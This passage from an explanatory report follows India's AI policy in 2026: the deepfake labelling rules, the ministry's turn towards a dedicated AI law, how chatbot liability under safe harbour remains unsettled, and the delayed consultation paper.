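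Singh also promoted the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026 after earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two weeks before it opened, the ministry had more than 35,000 registrations. The summit was meant to show off Indian AI, so it was especially embarrassing when Galgotias University presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own invention. Officials asked the university to leave. The university was to blame for the false claim, although the organisers had given it a stand. The organisers were more directly responsible for the lapses in logistics and security that Business Today recalled.

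### The labelling rules

The ministry's first binding rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February 2026, the last scheduled day of the summit. The ministry had published a draft of them on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines. Vaishnaw said that people in Parliament and elsewhere had demanded action on deepfakes (Outlook Money). Krishnan said the next day that the government only wanted creators to label AI content and was not trying to restrict it (Rediff, *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it*, 2025). He said enforcement would apply only to unlawful content, "and that applies to any content, not just ..." (Metro Vaartha, 2025).

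The ministry notified the final version on 10 February as an amendment to the IT Rules. It covers realistic images, video and audio that a computer has created or altered and that people could mistake for a real person or event. It does not cover AI-generated text, as the law firm Freshfields noted. A service that lets people make or share such material must label it clearly and embed metadata in the file with an identifier that points back to the service. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answers.

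The human rights group WITNESS, which works on video evidence, had commented on the draft. Much of the comparison below comes from WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | AI output in general | Realistic audio and visual content |
| Routine editing, such as colour correction | No clear exclusion | Excluded |
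| Size of label | At least 10% of the image, or of an audio clip's length | Prominent, with no minimum size |
| Traceable metadata | Required | Required where technically feasible |
| Automated tools to block unlawful AI content | Not in the draft | Required |
| Giving a user's identity to a victim who complains | Not in the draft | Allowed, in line with other law |
| Time to obey a removal order | 36 hours, under the existing rules | Three hours |

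The consultation improved the labelling rules. A label across a tenth of every picture would have been ugly and of little extra use, and the draft could have forced a photographer to label a photo because she had used AI to reduce noise. But the ministry also added duties without consulting anyone on them. The shorter deadlines apply to all unlawful content, not just AI-generated posts, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) pointed out. Platforms have only two hours to act on a complaint about intimate images.

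Suppose a comedian uses an AI tool to make a realistic video of a state minister asleep at his desk. Labelling it takes her little effort and tells viewers that the scene is invented. If an authority then orders the platform to remove the video as unlawful, the platform has three hours, perhaps in the middle of the night, to decide whether the order is valid. It risks losing its safe harbour if it wrongly refuses, so its safest choice is to delete the video. WITNESS objected that the rules do not require the platform to tell the comedian or let her appeal.

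WITNESS also doubted that the technical checks would work, because detection tools still make many mistakes. A platform might label a genuine recording of police violence as synthetic and miss a skilful fake. This is a serious objection to using detectors as proof, but a weaker one to using them to pick out videos for a person to check. Six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected a reference that cited only the code of criminal procedure when it should also have cited the penal code.

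The labelling requirement was consistent with what Krishnan had said about light regulation. It was made by amending existing rules, and the drafting committee had called for immediate action on deepfakes. But the duty to block unlawful content went well beyond labelling and contradicted his October account, because it requires a platform to judge whether a video would break any Indian law before anyone sees it.

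Officials had promised light regulation mainly to companies that build and use AI, and the new duties applied mainly to platforms, over which the ministry already had rule-making power. The boundary between these groups was still unclear. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), Prasada told the Lok Sabha in July 2026 that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does. The drafting committee had asked the ministry to settle that question by amending the Information Technology Act.

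## The turn towards an AI law: April to December 2026

### New duties under the old Act

In the spring of 2026 MeitY was still following the policy Prasada had given Parliament in December, which was to rely on existing laws. In April the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate ministries' work on AI, and an expert committee to advise it. The Guidelines had recommended both bodies. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the Indian software company Persistent Systems, wrote in her IAPP column, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, that their creation suggested the ministry was carrying out its plan (Nadkarni, 2026).

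The ministry also took comments until 7 May on another amendment to the IT Rules. Under the draft, intermediaries would have to obey the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk losing safe harbour, according to *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners. This would make an advisory almost as strong as a rule. As its one check, the draft would require the ministry to put each advisory in writing and state its legal basis. The permission requirement of March 2024 would probably have failed that check.

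Another proposal would require labels on AI-generated video to stay visible throughout. Both amendments would tighten the ministry's control of platforms but add little to its power over AI developers that are not intermediaries.

### Vaishnaw and Krishnan call for a law

On 9 June the news agency PTI asked Vaishnaw whether India would pass a dedicated AI law or keep amending the Information Technology Act. He answered, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law", and explained that AI had changed the world since Parliament passed the Act in 2000. He said the government was talking to the industry and wanted to keep citizens safe without stopping innovation, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

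Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*, contrasted this with the minister's reply of April 2023. The contrast with December 2025 is sharper. The minister had softened his 2023 reply long before the PTI interview, but his ministry had ruled out a cross-sector law "at this stage" less than six months before it. His stated reason does not explain the change, because the Act was just as out of date in December.

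In her July column, Nadkarni suggested that the government might put its AI provisions into the general rewrite of the Information Technology Act that it had been planning for some time. That would revive the idea behind Chandrasekhar's Digital India Act.

At a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July, Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that new threats might need a new law. He said that he and Vaishnaw had always promised to look at regulation "when the time is right", and that "the time is getting right", according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

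Krishnan's claim of consistency is fair about his own position. In December 2025, The Week reported, he wanted to avoid new laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", which left room for one. The claim is less accurate about Vaishnaw, whose reply of April 2023 contained no such condition. Neither man had explained what would make it the right time for a law, so almost any later decision would have fit what they had said.

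On 9 July Krishnan said the ministry would start consulting different groups and drafting the law. He also said other ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI since the February summit. Ten days later he was more cautious. He told the television channel NDTV Profit that the ministry wanted guardrails that AI platforms "must follow", but that the law had to keep pace with the technology and designing it would "take some time". ProKerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported that India had exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI infrastructure and computing.

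### Prasada's replies and liability for chatbots

On 29 July, less than three weeks after Krishnan announced the drafting, Prasada told Parliament in a written reply that if the government considered legislation necessary, it would follow the usual procedures. This was much less definite than Krishnan's announcement, and it suggests that the ministry had not yet formally decided to legislate. The two statements are compatible, because officials can draft a bill that ministers never approve.

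The member, Manish Tewari, had mainly asked whether AI services such as chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. Prasada answered that this depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a surgeon. The chatbot first reproduces a paragraph about her from a newspaper's website, then falsely adds in its next answer that she has lost her licence. She sues the company that runs the chatbot. The company can argue that the first answer only passed on the newspaper's words, as a search engine does, but the chatbot itself made up the claim in the second.

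If the company is an intermediary for the second answer too, it may have safe harbour. If not, it must defend itself under ordinary defamation law. Prasada's test leaves at least three things unsettled:

- A court could judge the chatbot as a whole or look at each answer separately. The Act defines an intermediary in relation to a "particular" electronic record, which favours looking at each answer.
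- Section 79 normally withholds protection from a service that selects or modifies the information it transmits. A chatbot arguably does both whenever it writes a summary.
- The surgeon's own hospital might run the chatbot under its name on a model that it rents from another company. Prasada did not explain how the two would share the blame.

Tewari had also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish services that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Such guidelines could have settled the surgeon's case, but Prasada gave Tewari only the general test.

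Either clear answer would have been awkward for the ministry. If every chatbot were an intermediary, AI companies could claim safe harbour for text their own systems had generated. If none were, they might fall outside the IT Rules altogether, including the labelling duties the ministry had introduced in February. Those duties cover services that let people create AI content, so the ministry must think at least some generators are intermediaries. The vague answer lets the ministry decide later, but AI companies cannot plan around it.

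In his other reply that week, on cyberattacks, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that AI could "lower attack costs" by automating the search for targets, exploiting software flaws quickly and writing convincing fraudulent messages in many languages. Most of the government response he described was work by CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, according to ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). CERT-In had issued an advisory on frontier AI (the most capable models) in April and a plan for protecting digital infrastructure in May. In June it told technology suppliers to test their products with AI and fix the flaws. It also ran ten exercises in June and July for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, including banks, power companies and hospitals. The government did all this without a new AI law, so the reply only weakly supports the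 view that cyberattacks made one necessary.

### The promise of a consultation paper

Vaishnaw was milder in September than he had been in June. In an interview that the Telugu news site Gulte (2026) reported on 18 September, he said AI needed some rules to keep users safe, but that the government did not want to obstruct the technology. The government was still discussing with technology companies whether more rules were needed.

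On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw gave the first deadline, promising a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He said it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). A consultation paper asks the public and companies for their views and has no legal force. In India it usually comes well before a bill.

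He called safety the most important topic. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that the paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, other harms to users, psychological disorders, training for workers and ways to ensure nobody is left behind. These topics need very different kinds of policy, since Parliament could fine a company that releases a dangerous model, but retraining workers mostly takes money and teachers.

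Vaishnaw's wording also made the deadline look optimistic. He said "I'll request the department to come out with" the paper, which sounds as if officials had not started it. Krishnan, however, had announced in July that drafting would start.

Vaishnaw added that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) linked this to the growing threat from cyberattacks and deepfakes. He could have meant that companies should keep regulating themselves, as under the Guidelines, which AI companies would welcome, or that a law should make them pay when their systems cause harm, which they might fight.

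In the same speech he also said the ministry would keep buying computing power. The government estimated that it needed another 10,000 GPUs, and it planned to invite bids for 5,000 first, under contracts of up to five years.

On 23 October, Vaishnaw went further, telling the NDTV World Summit in Delhi that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and a law was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). But the consultation paper was now due only in the "coming weeks". He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the industries adopting AI quickly but proposed no duties for them, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

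He also wanted people to oversee AI systems and their use, and called on the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He had told Parliament in 2024 that India was in the top four, so he presumably included it. Common principles could save developers from repeating the same safety tests in every country. Agreement would be harder than he implied, because the group would probably include both the United States and China.

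### The techno-legal approach

In October Vaishnaw repeated that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" solution. He had set out the same approach at Davos on 20 January, on the panel "AI Power Play, No Referees" (Digital India, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, 2026). There he argued for combining strong legislation with Indian-made technical tools whose results would stand up in court (Patel, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, 2026).

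By late July, the IndiaAI Mission was funding 13 projects to develop tools in areas such as deepfake detection, privacy, bias and risk assessment.

The approach makes good sense for deepfakes, where a ban is of little use if nobody can tell which videos are fake. But evidence for a court must meet a much higher standard. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos. If a platform received a million genuine videos and a thousand fakes, the detector would flag 900 fakes and 10,000 genuine videos. Only about one flagged video in twelve would be fake, so a judge should not convict anyone on a flag alone.

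Technical tools may also help where a law is hard to enforce. Krishnan complained in July that many providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, serve Indians from abroad without registering in India. He wanted both technical and legal solutions. An AI developer with no office in India could pose the same problem, because Indian officials would struggle to fine it.

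The phrase is a poor guide to whether the ministry will legislate. Vaishnaw used it in January, when the ministry still saw no need for a cross-sector law, and again in October, when he was promising regulation.

### The delay

The month Vaishnaw had allowed for the consultation paper ended on 8 November, and by 6 December the ministry had still not published it. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which noted that the delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

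This explanation is plausible, because encryption protects bank transfers and private messages, and an AI safety paper that ignored a new threat to them would look dated. Krishnan had also warned in July that the speed of the technology would make a law hard to design.

This is a better reason to delay a bill than to delay a consultation paper, however. The ministry could have described the new models and asked the public what to do about them. If it waits for the technology to settle, it may wait for years. The ministry had also missed its own earlier deadlines on AI, most badly with the deepfake regulation that Vaishnaw promised in 2023.

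### Why the ministry changed its mind

EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say on 23 October what had prompted the change. He and Krishnan had given partial reasons at other times. Vaishnaw cited the Act's age in June and stressed deepfakes in October. Krishnan spoke of new threats, and on 19 July he pointed out that the United States, once "the loudest voice against AI regulation", was now restricting access to some frontier models.

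The American restrictions came too late to have started the turn towards an AI law. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Vaishnaw had already called for a new law on 9 June. The restrictions could still have influenced Krishnan, who first spoke publicly of a separate law on 3 July, two days after the models became available again.

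Deepfakes were an old problem by then, and the ministry had just made rules about them. Vaishnaw told his audience in October that they were becoming much harder to recognise. That is a reason to cover them in a new law, but it does not explain why he first wanted one in June.

The timing fits concern about cyberattacks better. In April Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because its hacking ability had improved sharply, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). CERT-In published its advisory on frontier AI the same month. By early June the Reserve Bank of India had given banks until the end of the month to report on their weaknesses against such attacks. On 5 June, four days before Vaishnaw's interview, Reserve Bank deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman said publicly that Mythos-class models were occupying the attention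 of the government and its financial regulators, as Nadkarni reported.

The connection is still an inference. In June, Vaishnaw gave the age of the Act as his reason, not hacking. Krishnan came closest to making the link on 3 July, when he discussed AI and cybersecurity together and said "We may need to make a new law".

There was pressure at home too. The ministry sent Meta, the owner of Facebook, a notice after investigations found paid advertisements with child sexual abuse material on its platforms. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why victims had to go to court over clearly abusive material. But a preliminary ruling by the Delhi High Court on 24 July made a new law seem less urgent. The court found that copyright law's fair dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of a news agency's work for training.

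Nadkarni described these cases alongside the planned law but did not claim that they had caused it. The rulings came after Vaishnaw's June interview, so they could at most have strengthened a view he already held. Nadkarni, who works in the software industry, thought a central law could bring order to the current mix of principles, industry rules and court decisions, provided it did not slow innovation.

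She also reported a dispute over WhatsApp usernames that a new law might have to settle. After WhatsApp announced on 29 June that usernames would be optional, the ministry feared that fraudsters would use them to impersonate people. It gave WhatsApp three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79, and asked it to hold the feature back in India until a consultation was over. The demand raised the question of whether officials were using safe harbour to require approval for products before launch, as the ministry had briefly tried to do with AI models in March 2024.
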